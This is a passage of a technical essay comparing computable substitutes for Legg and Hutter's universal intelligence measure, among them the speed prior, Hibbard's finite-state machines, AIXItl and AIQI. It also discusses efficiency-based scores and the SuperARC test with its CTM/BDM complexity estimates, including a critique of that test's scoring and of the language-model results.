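The same applies to the weights. Suppose the shortest program for an environment has 20 bits and takes 2^30 steps to respond, and no faster program has fewer than 50 bits. The environment's weight is about a millionth under K and a billion times smaller under Ktmax. If only the weights changed, the new score would sum over the same environments, but the slow ones would contribute almost nothing. A worked case below shows that this can reverse the order of two agents.

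The 2010 test changes much more than the weights:

| | Υ | C-test | Anytime test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | K | Kt | Ktmax |
| Problems | Every computable environment with a total reward of at most 1 | Letter series with one clearly simplest pattern | Balanced, reward-sensitive environments |
| Influence of hard problems | Halves with each bit | Depends on the mix of questions | Depends on how well the agent does |
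| Agent's speed | Ignored | Ignored | Counts in the timed version |

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that their changes produce "several new intelligence tests and hence new intelligence definitions", and they hold that a sufficiently general and formal test is itself a definition. They pair AIXI with Υ, and the versions that count time with agents such as MC-AIXI or one based on Levin's search method. AIXI would score zero on the timed test because it could never finish choosing an action.

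Even so, they keep the name "universal intelligence" and the letter Υ for their new versions, distinguished only by small numerals from ii to vi. Someone who proved that AIXI has the highest Υ and then measured a machine's Υ with the timed test would be using the same symbol for two quantities. On the second, AIXI would score no higher than an agent that does nothing.

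## Limits on computing resources built into the measure

The timed test takes an agent's speed into account, but Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition. To include them, one can give less weight to slow environments, admit only agents that stay within a time limit, or make the score depend on how much computing the agent does. Only changes to the environments or their weights can make the result computable.

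### The speed prior

A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing any evidence. AIXI's prior gives each string the probability that a universal machine would print it if fed coin tosses. This prior makes simple strings likely, but it is uncomputable. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative, the speed prior, which Legg and Hutter mention as a possible replacement for K.

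Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define it through a procedure that works in phases. In phase i, the procedure runs every program of up to i bits, and a program with ℓ bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one. The speed prior of a string x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

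where the first sum runs over all phases i, and the second over the programs p that print x in phase i. This is the probability of producing x in a game of chance. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and calls the number of tosses i. The player then writes a program by tossing more coins, and runs it for the time that phase i allows.

The speed prior is computable because the phases after phase k have a combined probability of 2^(−k). Running the first 30 phases takes about 62 billion steps and misses less than a billionth of the total probability. The lower bounds on the weights in Υ have no such guarantee of accuracy.

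An error of one billionth is large for a long string, whose probability may be far smaller. Filan and colleagues show that 2n phases, plus some smaller terms, are enough to estimate the probability of any n-bit string to within a given percentage. The number of steps grows exponentially with n, and this guarantee takes more than 10^60 steps for 100 bits.

No method can approximate the speed prior for every string in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length n. If one could, then, as in Leike's argument about Υ, another polynomial-time program could always print the bit to which the approximation gives the lower probability, and a predictor that used the approximation would be wrong every time. This would contradict a proof by Filan and colleagues that on any sequence a program generates in polynomial time, the speed prior's errors grow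 only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

Filan and colleagues also define a variant in which a program of length ℓ that prints x in t steps contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t. In Schmidhuber's version it contributes roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t, so length counts twice. A 10-bit program that takes 2^20 steps and a 20-bit program that takes 2^10 steps contribute equally in the variant, but in Schmidhuber's version the shorter program contributes about a thousand times more. The variant provably predicts well even when the sequence involves chance, as long as a program can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time. It is not known whether Schmidhuber's version does too. However, their method for computing the variant takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

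The speed prior applies to strings, whereas an environment also responds to actions. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, suggest restating Υ with the speed prior but don't work out the details. They point out that an environment's running time can depend on what the agent does. For example, a physical simulation takes longer to update if the agent jumps into a liquid.

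Υ could weight each history by the length of the environment's program and the time the program took to produce that history, as the variant does for strings. Υ would then be computable even without a discount. This would hold even for an environment that gives a reward only when some program halts, because a reward that arrives after t steps would count for at most 1/t of the environment's full weight. A tester who simulates a million steps therefore knows that later steps can change the score by no more than a millionth of that weight. But this weighting brings back a preference for early rewards, which Legg and Hutter had avoided by leaving out the discount.

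The speed prior also penalizes only the environment's computation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter considers an agent that has to decrypt a message without the secret key. AIXI would need very little information to learn this task, because a short program can solve it by finding the two primes whose product is the public key and then decrypting the message. Real computers are extremely slow at finding the primes of a large key, but the environment only has to multiply two primes and encrypt a message, which is quick. A speed-weighted Υ would still reward AIXI for computation that no existing machine could do.

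### Hibbard's finite-state machines

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, limits the environments more drastically, to finite-state machines. Each has a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for every combination of state and action. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits, which would make the universe itself a finite-state machine with at most 2^(10^90) states.

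An agent's score is a weighted average of its reward over all machines with between L and H states. Machines of the same size have equal weight, and each runs for a limited number of steps. The lower limit L prevents a few tiny machines from dominating the score. Because of the upper limit H, the weights needn't shrink towards zero as machines get larger, and a designer can even give larger machines more weight. Hibbard notes that Υ, too, depends almost entirely on finitely many environments.

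Hibbard's definition doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity, so a program can compute the score of any computable agent as a finite sum. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, the number of machines grows from about three million with three states to about 10^32 with ten. A tester can sample machines by filling in a machine's transition table at random, much as AIQ samples programs.

Hibbard then proves that if no machine ever returns to a state it has left, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs machines whose tables differ in only one entry. Suppose one machine gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, and the other gives 0. The agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that entry, and neither machine uses the entry again. Across all the machines, every possible reward is therefore equally common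 at each step, whatever the agent does. Mathematicians call results of this kind No Free Lunch theorems, after a 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems.

A small example shows how much an agent can gain if states repeat. Suppose a machine has one state and two actions, and each action always gives a reward of either 0 or 1. There are four such machines. An agent that always chooses the same action averages 0.5 per step across them. A second agent tries one action and switches if the reward is 0. Over ten steps, this agent gets the full reward in two machines, misses one reward in the third and gets nothing in the fourth, for an average of 0.725 per step.

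Hibbard thinks the condition holds in the physical world, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning exactly to an earlier state. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure must favour environments whose past helps to predict their future. His revised measure draws its environments from programs of limited length, written in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations.

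Legg and Hutter answer No Free Lunch objections to Υ by pointing out that it doesn't weight all environments equally. Hibbard's theorem supports this answer by showing that, when situations never repeat exactly, one agent can outscore another only if the weights are unequal. A finite measure that drops Kolmogorov complexity (K) therefore needs some other way of favouring predictable environments.

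### AIXItl, an agent with limits

AIXItl, which Hutter describes in the same work as the decryption example, is a computable relative of AIXI. The t and l stand for limits on computing time per action and program length. Hutter first tried having the agent consider only environments with short, fast programs. This agent is computable, but he can show only that it matches agents that search every possible future by brute force. He calls it practically useless, because a chess program that searches this way in a reasonable time plays very poorly.

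AIXItl instead applies the limits to programs that choose actions. Each program must output an estimate of its future reward along with its action, and AIXItl uses these estimates to choose between programs:

1. It checks every possible proof up to a certain length, and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their reward.
2. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs on the history so far.
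3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a useless program could take control by outputting an enormous estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Here, one program counts as at least as intelligent as another if its estimate is at least as high after every possible history, so the comparison doesn't use Υ. A program that always outputs an estimate of zero therefore ranks at the bottom, however well it acts. Hutter acknowledges that a program may choose good actions quickly but take far too long to justify them with a high estimate, and that some estimates may be sound without having a short proof. AIXItl can also switch programs halfway through a task, which Hutter compares to a chess player having to continue somebody else's game.

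AIXItl takes about 2^l times as long per action as the programs it runs. If l is 30 bits and each program takes a millisecond, AIXItl needs 12 days for every action. If l is 40 bits, it needs 35 years. Checking the proofs in advance takes far longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program, and each extra bit doubles the number of candidate proofs.

Restricting the set of agents doesn't make Υ computable, because the sum still runs over every environment, with weights that depend on K. Υ(π) is uncomputable even for a single simple agent. AIXItl works around this problem by relying on provable lower bounds on expected reward.

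AIXI models its environment and plans ahead, whereas most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns directly which actions lead to reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces a model-free agent, AIQI, and proves that it can come close to optimal behaviour in general environments. AIQI predicts from past experience how much reward will follow each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally acts at random.

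Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within a chosen margin of the best possible in every environment that meets their conditions. If each step of delay halves a reward's value and the margin is 0.1, AIQI can achieve this by looking eight steps ahead, rounding the total reward down to a multiple of 1/200, and acting at random once in 200 steps.

The predictor is more demanding than these modest settings. Its hypotheses must include a true one about AIQI's future rewards, which depend on AIQI's behaviour and therefore on the predictor itself. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. They also tested a computable approximation of AIQI.

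This work makes the agent somewhat more tractable, since it no longer needs a model or a plan, but Υ is as hard to compute as before. Kim and Lee mention the measure only as background, and their theorem doesn't give AIQI's score, because it concerns what happens eventually, while Υ counts rewards from the start. With the halving discount, an agent could earn nothing in its first 20 steps, behave perfectly from then on and still have a Υ close to zero. Conversely, AIXI has the highest possible Υ, but Kim and Lee cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can have this kind of eventual guarantee with a margin below a quarter.

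### Dividing reward by effort

A measure can also include the agent's computing effort directly in its score. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel starts from a generalised version of Υ that separates goals from environments and allows weights that don't come from K. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he defines efficient pragmatic general intelligence as an agent's expected performance, normalised by the computing effort it spends on each goal. If two agents perform equally well, the one that uses less computing scores higher.

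Schaul and colleagues consider this approach seriously flawed, because an agent that acts randomly and extremely fast can exploit it. Suppose a careful agent earns a reward of 0.9 using 1,000 computing steps and a random agent earns 0.1 using one. Dividing reward by steps gives the careful agent a score of 0.0009 and the random agent 0.1. Balanced environments, where a random agent earns nothing on average, would prevent this result. But an agent that followed a trivial rule and earned 0.01 in a single step would still score about 11 times as much as the careful one.

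A milder penalty reduces the problem, but someone has to choose its strength. *CPR-IE* (2026) derives an efficiency score that multiplies its components together, each raised to a power, and treats the exponents as uncertain. If we divided the reward in the example by the number of steps raised to the power a, the careful agent would beat the random one when a was below about 0.32 and lose when it was higher.

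Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same time budget. The agent can spend part of the budget learning, when its rewards don't count, and it chooses when evaluation begins. Its score is the average reward over the episodes it completes after that. Because the score is an average, an agent gains nothing by rushing through more episodes. They considered rewarding improvement between early and late episodes instead, but an agent could then raise its score by deliberately doing badly at first.

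The budget can affect which agent wins. An agent that learns slowly but eventually plays very well may lose with a budget of an hour and win with a budget of a week. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that calling a system "general" is not a stable claim without an explicit resource budget, and treats the budget and the distribution of tasks as part of the claim's meaning.

Dividing by effort or setting a budget does not make Υ computable if the weights still depend on K. Schaul and colleagues also replace K with the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its running time, and limit the environments to games.

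### Whether resources belong in the definition

Legg and Hutter discuss several definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources, including AI researcher Pei Wang's, which is the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". They call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if the limits are unavoidable, every agent faces them anyway and the definition needn't mention them. If the limits are avoidable, for instance because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

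They still describe getting the most intelligence out of each unit of computing as a key goal of AI research, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence, much as a car's fuel consumption is separate from its top speed. They also note that Υ already rewards agents that learn quickly from little data. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) rewards agents for using less computing as well as less data.

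Hibbard finds Wang's case for including limits convincing. A defender of Wang also has a good reply to the rat example, which is an objection to dividing achievement by resources, as Goertzel does. Wang's definition doesn't divide by anything. It describes an agent that has too little knowledge and too little time but has to act anyway. By this definition, a rat and a human who cope equally well with that situation are equally intelligent.

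The defender can also argue that limits matter. All real agents have limited computing resources, but Υ also ranks agents that nobody could build, and its environments wait as long as necessary for each action. An agent therefore gets no credit for deciding well what to compute, what to ignore and when to stop thinking. If intelligence consists largely of making such decisions well, Υ measures something other than intelligence.

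A lookup table illustrates the disagreement. Suppose an agent has five possible actions and five possible percepts, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. A table of AIXI's choices for the first 20 steps, after every possible sequence of percepts, would have about 24 trillion entries and would fit on a single large hard disk. An agent that followed this table for 20 steps and then repeated one action forever would have a Υ within a millionth of AIXI's, although nobody knows how to fill in the table. Legg and Hutter accept such results, saying they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. A defender of Wang would object that this agent only retrieves stored answers and stops adapting after step 20.

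Legg and Hutter's best reply is that a real machine's limits are already part of π. A chess program that has one minute per move follows a different rule from the same program with an hour, so the two have different scores. If a lack of time makes an agent choose worse actions, its Υ falls without any extra term in the formula. This is a good answer for real machines, but it means that a machine has no single Υ until someone specifies its hardware and time per action. The same applies to a person. A machine might have a higher Υ than a person when both have a second per action and a lower one when both have an hour.

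## SuperARC and estimated algorithmic complexity

The speed prior and the other resource-limited measures replace Kolmogorov complexity (K) with something computable. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his co-workers have instead spent more than a decade estimating K itself for very short strings. In 2026, Zenil, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues used these estimates in SuperARC, a test meant to check claims that an AI system has general or superhuman intelligence. Like the C-test, it requires finding the rule behind a sequence. They gave it to 28 language models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

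### Counting what small machines print

The estimates rely on the coding theorem, which links a string's complexity to how often random programs print it. If m(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin tosses prints x, then

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + a constant

A string that turns up once in 1,024 random programs therefore has a complexity of about 10 bits, apart from the constant.

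No program can compute m(x) exactly, because some random programs run forever. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2014) approximated it in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* by running every Turing machine of a given small size and counting how often each output appeared. They call this the coding theorem method (CTM).

Each of these machines works on an endless tape of cells that hold 0 or 1, and is in one of n states. For every combination of state and symbol, a rule tells the machine to write a symbol and then either stop or move one cell left or right and enter one of the n states. There are 4n + 2 possible rules for each of the 2n combinations, so there are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines. Each machine runs twice, once on a tape of 0s and once on a tape of 1s. Its output is the contents of the cells it has visited when it stops.

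There are only 10,000 machines with two states, few enough to work through by hand. Of their 20,000 runs, 6,088 stop, and 508 of those produce the string 01. In 400 of the 508, the machine writes one symbol, moves to the next cell, switches to its second state, writes the other symbol and stops. The other 108 take a longer route. The frequency of 01 is therefore 508/6,088, or about 0.083, and −log₂ of that gives an estimated complexity of 3.6 bits. The string 0 comes from 2,000 runs, which gives 1.6 bits.

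Soler-Toscano and colleagues studied machines with up to five states. There are about 27 trillion five-state machines, but they used symmetries to avoid running most of them. For four states, mathematicians had proved that a machine still running after 107 steps will never stop. In 2014 nobody had proved a limit for five states, and one five-state machine was known to stop after 47,176,870 steps. Soler-Toscano and colleagues cut off every run at 500 steps, so their counts leave out any machine that stops later.

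### Longer strings, and the case against file compressors

Strings of more than a dozen or so bits are too rare among the outputs of such small machines. The block decomposition method (BDM), the subject of *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016), cuts a longer string into blocks that CTM has already covered and adds up the estimates:

BDM(x) = Σ [CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ mᵢ]

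The sum runs over the different blocks xᵢ, and mᵢ is the number of times each appears. With the two-state estimates, 01010101 is the block 01 repeated four times, so its total is 3.6 + 2 = 5.6 bits. The string 00011011 contains four different blocks, each with an estimate of 3.6 bits, for a total of 14.3 bits.

The estimate depends on the block size. The string 001001001001 comes to 12.0 bits in blocks of three and 13.7 in blocks of two, because blocks of two cut across the repeating pattern. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that changing the block size can change how sequences rank.

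A much more common way to estimate K is to run a file compressor such as GZIP and measure the compressed size, as the anYnt researchers did for their prototype. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, gives two reasons for rejecting this. First, compressors add instructions of their own to every file, and these make up most of the compressed size of a short string. Compressed size separates the 12-bit strings into only two to four groups, while CTM separates them into 36. Second, compressors of this kind look only for repetition. A very short program can write out 123456789101112 and so on forever, but no stretch of digits repeats more often than chance would suggest, so a compressor treats the output much as it would random digits.

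Vitányi defends the use of compressors on natural data. He assumes that such data contain no complicated mathematical constructions like the digits of π, and that their regularities are mostly the kind a good compressor finds. Zenil replies that simple progressions do occur in nature, for example in the growth of a population or the spread of an epidemic.

Zenil has the stronger argument for short strings. For long ones, BDM offers less of an improvement than the argument suggests, because once a string is much longer than the blocks in the table, BDM mostly counts repeated blocks. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that with limited computing power, BDM behaves at large scales exactly like Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the different blocks are spread. They criticise compressors for measuring the same thing.

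### The tasks and the score

The first experiment tested whether three forecasting models, Chronos, TimeGPT-1 and Lag-Llama, could predict the last digit of a binary string. On random strings, all three did about as well as guessing. On strings with a low estimated complexity for their length, such as 010101, Lag-Llama was right 70 per cent of the time and the other two were right barely 50 per cent of the time.

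The group then asked chatbots for formulas or programs that would produce whole-number sequences of three levels of complexity. The chatbots were less accurate on more complex sequences. ChatGPT also had to write programs in seven languages, from Python to the joke language ArnoldC. Most of its correct programs simply printed the sequence it had been given.

The headline score comes from a fourth experiment, SuperARC-seq. Each model received 100 short binary sequences, with a deliberately plain prompt and no examples, and had to give a formula that reproduced each one. The group sorted the answers into four classes: formulas that generate the sequence by some rule, formulas that only list the positions of the 1s, plain copies of the sequence, and wrong answers. The score is

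φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of rules, position lists and copies. Wrong answers earn nothing. The factors δ run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the answers in each class compress their sequences. To get them, the group divides the BDM of the sequence by the BDM of the formula, each expressed on a scale from the lowest to the highest value possible for an object of its size. It then passes the ratio through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and averages over the class.

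If a formula is exactly as complex as its sequence on this scale, the ratio is 1 and δ is 0.76. A model that copies all 100 sequences should therefore score about 0.008. A model that lists positions every time can't score more than 0.1.

Because of the rescaling, padding a formula with a long run of zeros, say in a comment that the computer ignores, raises its δ, whereas making a program longer never improves its score under K. The zeros add only a few bits to the formula's BDM but add far more to the highest BDM possible for a formula of that length, so the padded formula counts as simpler.

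### What the models scored

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't say when they tested each model, so the table gives release dates instead. The other figures are the score and counts of sequences out of 100.

| Model | Released | Rule | Positions | Copy | Wrong | Score φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 36 | 0.034 |
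| Claude 3.7 | Feb 2025 | 0 | 81 | 0 | 19 | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | Jun 2024 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 80 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | Jul 2024 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0.004 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 98 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.2 | Aug–Dec 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.000 |

The highest score is 0.042 out of 1. Only Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout found a rule for any sequence, and 15 of the 28 models got every sequence wrong. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google has announced Gemini 4 Argon, all in September 2026. The group says it will keep adding new models to an online table.

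The claim that newer versions often do worse has grown stronger over time. When an earlier version of the paper came out, King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) said that this happened "occasionally". Scores did fall clearly from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3.7 to the Claude 4 models. But they rose from zero for GPT-4o to 0.042 for GPT-4.5, and Llama 4 Scout did slightly better than the entry labelled only "Meta". Several other entries, such as "Gemini" and "Qwen", also have no version number, so it is hard to tell which earlier versions the later models have declined from. The group names Grok as the exception, but Grok 3 scored 0.001 and Grok 4 scored zero.

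The declines also have little to do with losing the ability to find rules, because GPT-4.5 never showed that ability. It listed the positions of the 1s correctly 100 times, while GPT-5 gave 100 wrong answers. A model that tries to find a real rule and gets one digit wrong scores lower than a model that copies, so some of the decline may come from newer models attempting more. That can hardly explain all of it, since GPT-4o mini copied all 100 strings without a mistake and it would be very strange if GPT-5.2 could not reproduce any of them. The failure may be real, or it may come from how the group asked for the answers or checked them. Someone would have to read the answers to find out.

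The group tested the score's robustness by drawing repeated samples from its 100 sequences, and the scores barely changed. This shows that the scores don't depend on a few lucky or unlucky sequences, but resampling can't detect a fault in the prompt or the marking, because it would affect every sample alike.

The models did noticeably better when Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues added 90 integer sequences to the test. The researchers attributed this to memory, since famous sequences appear in the training data along with their formulas, and based the ranking on binary strings alone. Memory is a plausible explanation, but another is that the integer sequences had more of a rule to find. Most short binary strings have no program much shorter than themselves, so listing the digits is close to the best anyone could do. The C-test avoided this problem by using only series with one clearly simplest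 pattern.

SuperARC-seq has no human baseline. The group cites earlier work in which people were best at producing random-looking sequences at age 25, but it expects people only to be capable of these tasks in principle, not to do well on them. If mathematicians also scored 0.04, that score would not be evidence that a machine falls short of human intelligence.

### The group's own system

AIXI and CTM/BDM share the top row of the group's ranking, above GPT-4.5, with a perfect score of 1.000. CTM/BDM is used here to find rules as well as to measure complexity. CTM keeps the machines that produced each string, so the system can look up programs that print the start of a sequence, run them further, discard those that get the next digit wrong and prefer the shortest of the rest. BDM joins such programs to cover longer sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call the combination neurosymbolic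 because it mixes statistics with explicit programs, and they argue that language models will progress only by moving in the same direction.

The perfect score differs from the results in the other rows because AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody ran it. The group writes that CTM/BDM "would achieve" perfect scores and that it excels "by design". CTM/BDM also ranked the binary strings by complexity, supplied the gold standard in the prediction task and graded how well each formula compresses, so it would be judged by standards it had set itself.

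The group replies that its system searches for actual programs instead of relying on BDM estimates, and that its conclusions depend on coarse patterns of failure, not on fine differences in complexity. The second point is fair as applied to the language models, because whether a formula reproduces a string doesn't depend on BDM. Even if every δ in the table were 1, GPT-4.5 would score only 0.1 and Claude 3.5 about 0.07. But this defence doesn't support the claim that CTM/BDM is better, because CTM/BDM had no comparable trial. A fairer contest would let the language models write and run code, since a short program can also search through small Turing machines.

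All four authors list an affiliation with Oxford Immune Algorithmics, a company that Zenil founded and that, according to King's College London, applies "Superintelligence to healthcare". They declare no competing interests.

They also present the uncomputability of K as an advantage, because a test that nobody can finish computing can't be gamed. But the test they ran uses a fixed list of 100 published sequences and a finite table of estimates, and a developer could train a model on both. The group can easily generate new sequences, which protects the test better than uncomputability does, but this would work just as well for a test with no connection to K.

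### Vitányi's criticism

Vitányi examined the coding theorem method in 2020 and concluded that it is "only suggestive and cannot be proved correct". His main objection is that the constant in the theorem includes the length of a description of the special machine that the proof uses to decode a complicated code. He puts that length at much more than 100 bits, while the method produces estimates below about 20 bits. If the method estimates a string's complexity at 10 bits, the theorem alone would allow a true complexity of 10 bits or of more than 100.

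He also objects that the papers refer to universal machines where the theory needs optimal ones. A universal machine can run any program, but it may require programs to be needlessly long. For example, if a machine accepts only programs written out twice in a row, it can still compute everything, but complexities double instead of shifting by a constant. *An Additively Optimal Interpreter for Approximating Kolmogorov Prefix Complexity* aims to make the estimates on an optimal machine. Optimality guarantees that complexities exceed those on any other machine by at most a constant, but that constant can be large.

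A third objection is that the probabilities in one version of the method add up to infinity, when they should add up to at most 1. Zenil answers that the frequencies from each batch of machines add up to 1, and that the method updates them as it includes larger machines. He says he never claimed that these frequencies were the theoretical probabilities.

He replies that the constant is a problem for every method, including compressors, and that experiments suggest it matters less than the theory allows. His group compared Turing machines with two quite different kinds of computer: cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours, and tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite the ends of a string. All three ranked short strings similarly, especially the ones they printed most often. Gregory Chaitin, one of the theory's founders, took this as a sign that the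 gap in its foundations was less serious in practice than people had assumed.

This is real evidence, and Vitányi's review doesn't discuss it. It supports the ranking of the simplest strings better than it supports the estimates in bits. Agreement is weakest for strings that machines rarely print. For example, the two-state machines print 001 six times and 000 four times, so 000 gets the higher complexity estimate, 10.6 bits against 10.0. Zenil reports that with three states, strings of a single repeated symbol are always the simplest of their length, up to eight symbols. He also acknowledges that the machines we find natural may agree because they share some bias.

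He is less consistent about the size of the constant. In one passage he says that he does not claim it is "under control". In another he quotes a statement from the website of his group's complexity calculator that the constant is apparently under control.

### Short strings and goals in general

Even if the estimates were exact, a high SuperARC score would show that a system is good at finding short programs for short strings. Strings don't respond to what a system does, whereas Υ measures how well an agent earns rewards in environments that respond to its actions.

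Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues treat prediction as planning. They prove that compressing a sequence well and predicting it well are equivalent, and they describe planning as generating several possible continuations and keeping those that fit the next observation. But the predictor's choices don't affect what comes next in a string. In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, an agent has to give up a small reward now to collect a larger one in the next cycle. Even if it could perfectly predict the results of resting and climbing, it would still have to compare them and choose. Genewein and colleagues describe theoretical work in which a predictor does most of what AIXI does, but that work concerns an ideal predictor faced with actions and rewards, which is very different from a formula for 100 short strings.

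The group concedes much of this, saying that a system could excel at SuperARC while completely lacking "goal-directed behaviour" and that the test covers only the kind of understanding involved in building scientific and mathematical theories. It also argues that because models improve on tests designed for people while their SuperARC scores fall, SuperARC must capture something distinct and arguably more fundamental. The divergence is good evidence that SuperARC measures something distinct, but no evidence that it measures something more fundamental, since a badly designed test would also diverge from the others.

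The shared top row of the ranking has the same problem. AIXI and CTM/BDM both get 1.000, although AIXI has a strictly higher Υ than any computable agent. CTM/BDM also isn't an agent yet. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe CTM as a criterion for choosing between models "rather than functioning as a decision-making agent of its own". To give it a Υ, somebody would have to add a rule that turns its predictions into actions, and the score would depend heavily on that rule.

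## Whether the substitutes agree with the definition and with each other

A computable substitute can rank two agents in the opposite order from Υ. Suppose the shortest program for the environment Slow has 5 bits and takes 2^20 steps (about a million) to respond, while the shortest program for the environment Fast has 12 bits and takes 2^4 steps (16). Agent A earns 0.9 in Slow and 0.1 in Fast, perhaps because its designer stored the results of Slow's long calculation in the agent. Agent B earns 0.1 in Slow and 0.9 in Fast.

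Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K depends only on program length. Kt adds the logarithm of running time to that length, so under weights of 2^(−Kt), Slow counts as 5 + 20 = 25 bits and Fast as 12 + 4 = 16.

| Weighting | Weight of Slow | Weight of Fast | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−K) | 2^(−5) | 2^(−12) | 0.0281 | 0.0033 |
| 2^(−Kt) | 2^(−25) | 2^(−16) | 0.0000016 | 0.0000137 |

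Agent A scores about eight times as high as agent B under K, but B scores about nine times as high as A under Kt. The order reverses because A does better in the Slow environment, B does better in Fast by the same amount, and the two measures weight these environments differently. Slow has 128 times the weight of Fast under K, while Fast has 512 times the weight of Slow under Kt.

Υ sums over infinitely many environments, and those the example omits could together weigh as much as 0.97. A leads by only about 0.025 under K, so B could still win overall by doing better in them. The example also assumes that Slow has no program much quicker than its shortest one. If a 12-bit program produced the same environment in 8 steps, Slow would count as 15 bits under Kt and A would win under both weightings. A real environment may also take longer to respond to some actions than to others, so its running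 time isn't a single number.

The substitutes can also disagree with each other. The next table shows the winner under four rules when only Slow's response time changes. Schmidhuber's speed prior counts program length roughly twice, and AIQ discards any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. For simplicity, all four rules use the same program lengths and count steps in the same way.

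| Steps Slow takes | Υ | Kt | Speed prior | AIQ's step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | A | A | A | A |
| 1,024 | A | A | A | B |
| 131,072 | A | B | A | B |
| 1,048,576 | A | B | B | B |

SuperARC would score neither agent, because it grades formulas for strings and gives no rewards. The other rules disagree only when a short program runs for a long time, so how often they disagree about real agents depends on how much environments with such programs affect the agents' scores.

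### What invariance up to a constant guarantees

Υ itself can also rank A and B in either order, depending on the reference machine, because the machine determines program lengths. Theorists usually reply that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), they therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines.

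A small constant can still reverse a ranking. Suppose that on another machine Slow takes 9 bits instead of 5, and Fast takes 8 instead of 12. Each complexity has changed by only four bits, but Fast now weighs twice as much as Slow, so B ranks first.

If the constant limits the change in every environment's complexity to c bits, no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^c, and neither does any agent's Υ. An agent that scores more than 2^(2c) times as high as another therefore stays ahead. But this guarantee is almost useless in practice, because every agent earns full reward, whatever it does, in the environment that Leike and Hutter call heaven. If heaven has a 10-bit program, every agent scores at least 1/1,024, and no agent can score more than 1,024 times as high as another. The guarantee then applies only if c is less than 5 bits, and a program that translates one ordinary programming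 language into another is far longer than that.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the constant is harmless if we fix two machines and then measure longer and longer pieces of a sequence, because the difference in complexity per digit goes to zero. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. Υ gives each environment a single weight, so there is no growing length that could make the constant negligible.

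### Leike and Hutter's results

Leike and Hutter change the machine by changing the weights. They scale down the weights from an ordinary machine and give most of the freed weight to one environment of their choice. Every environment keeps a positive weight within a constant factor of its original weight, so the new weighting is as universal as the old one.

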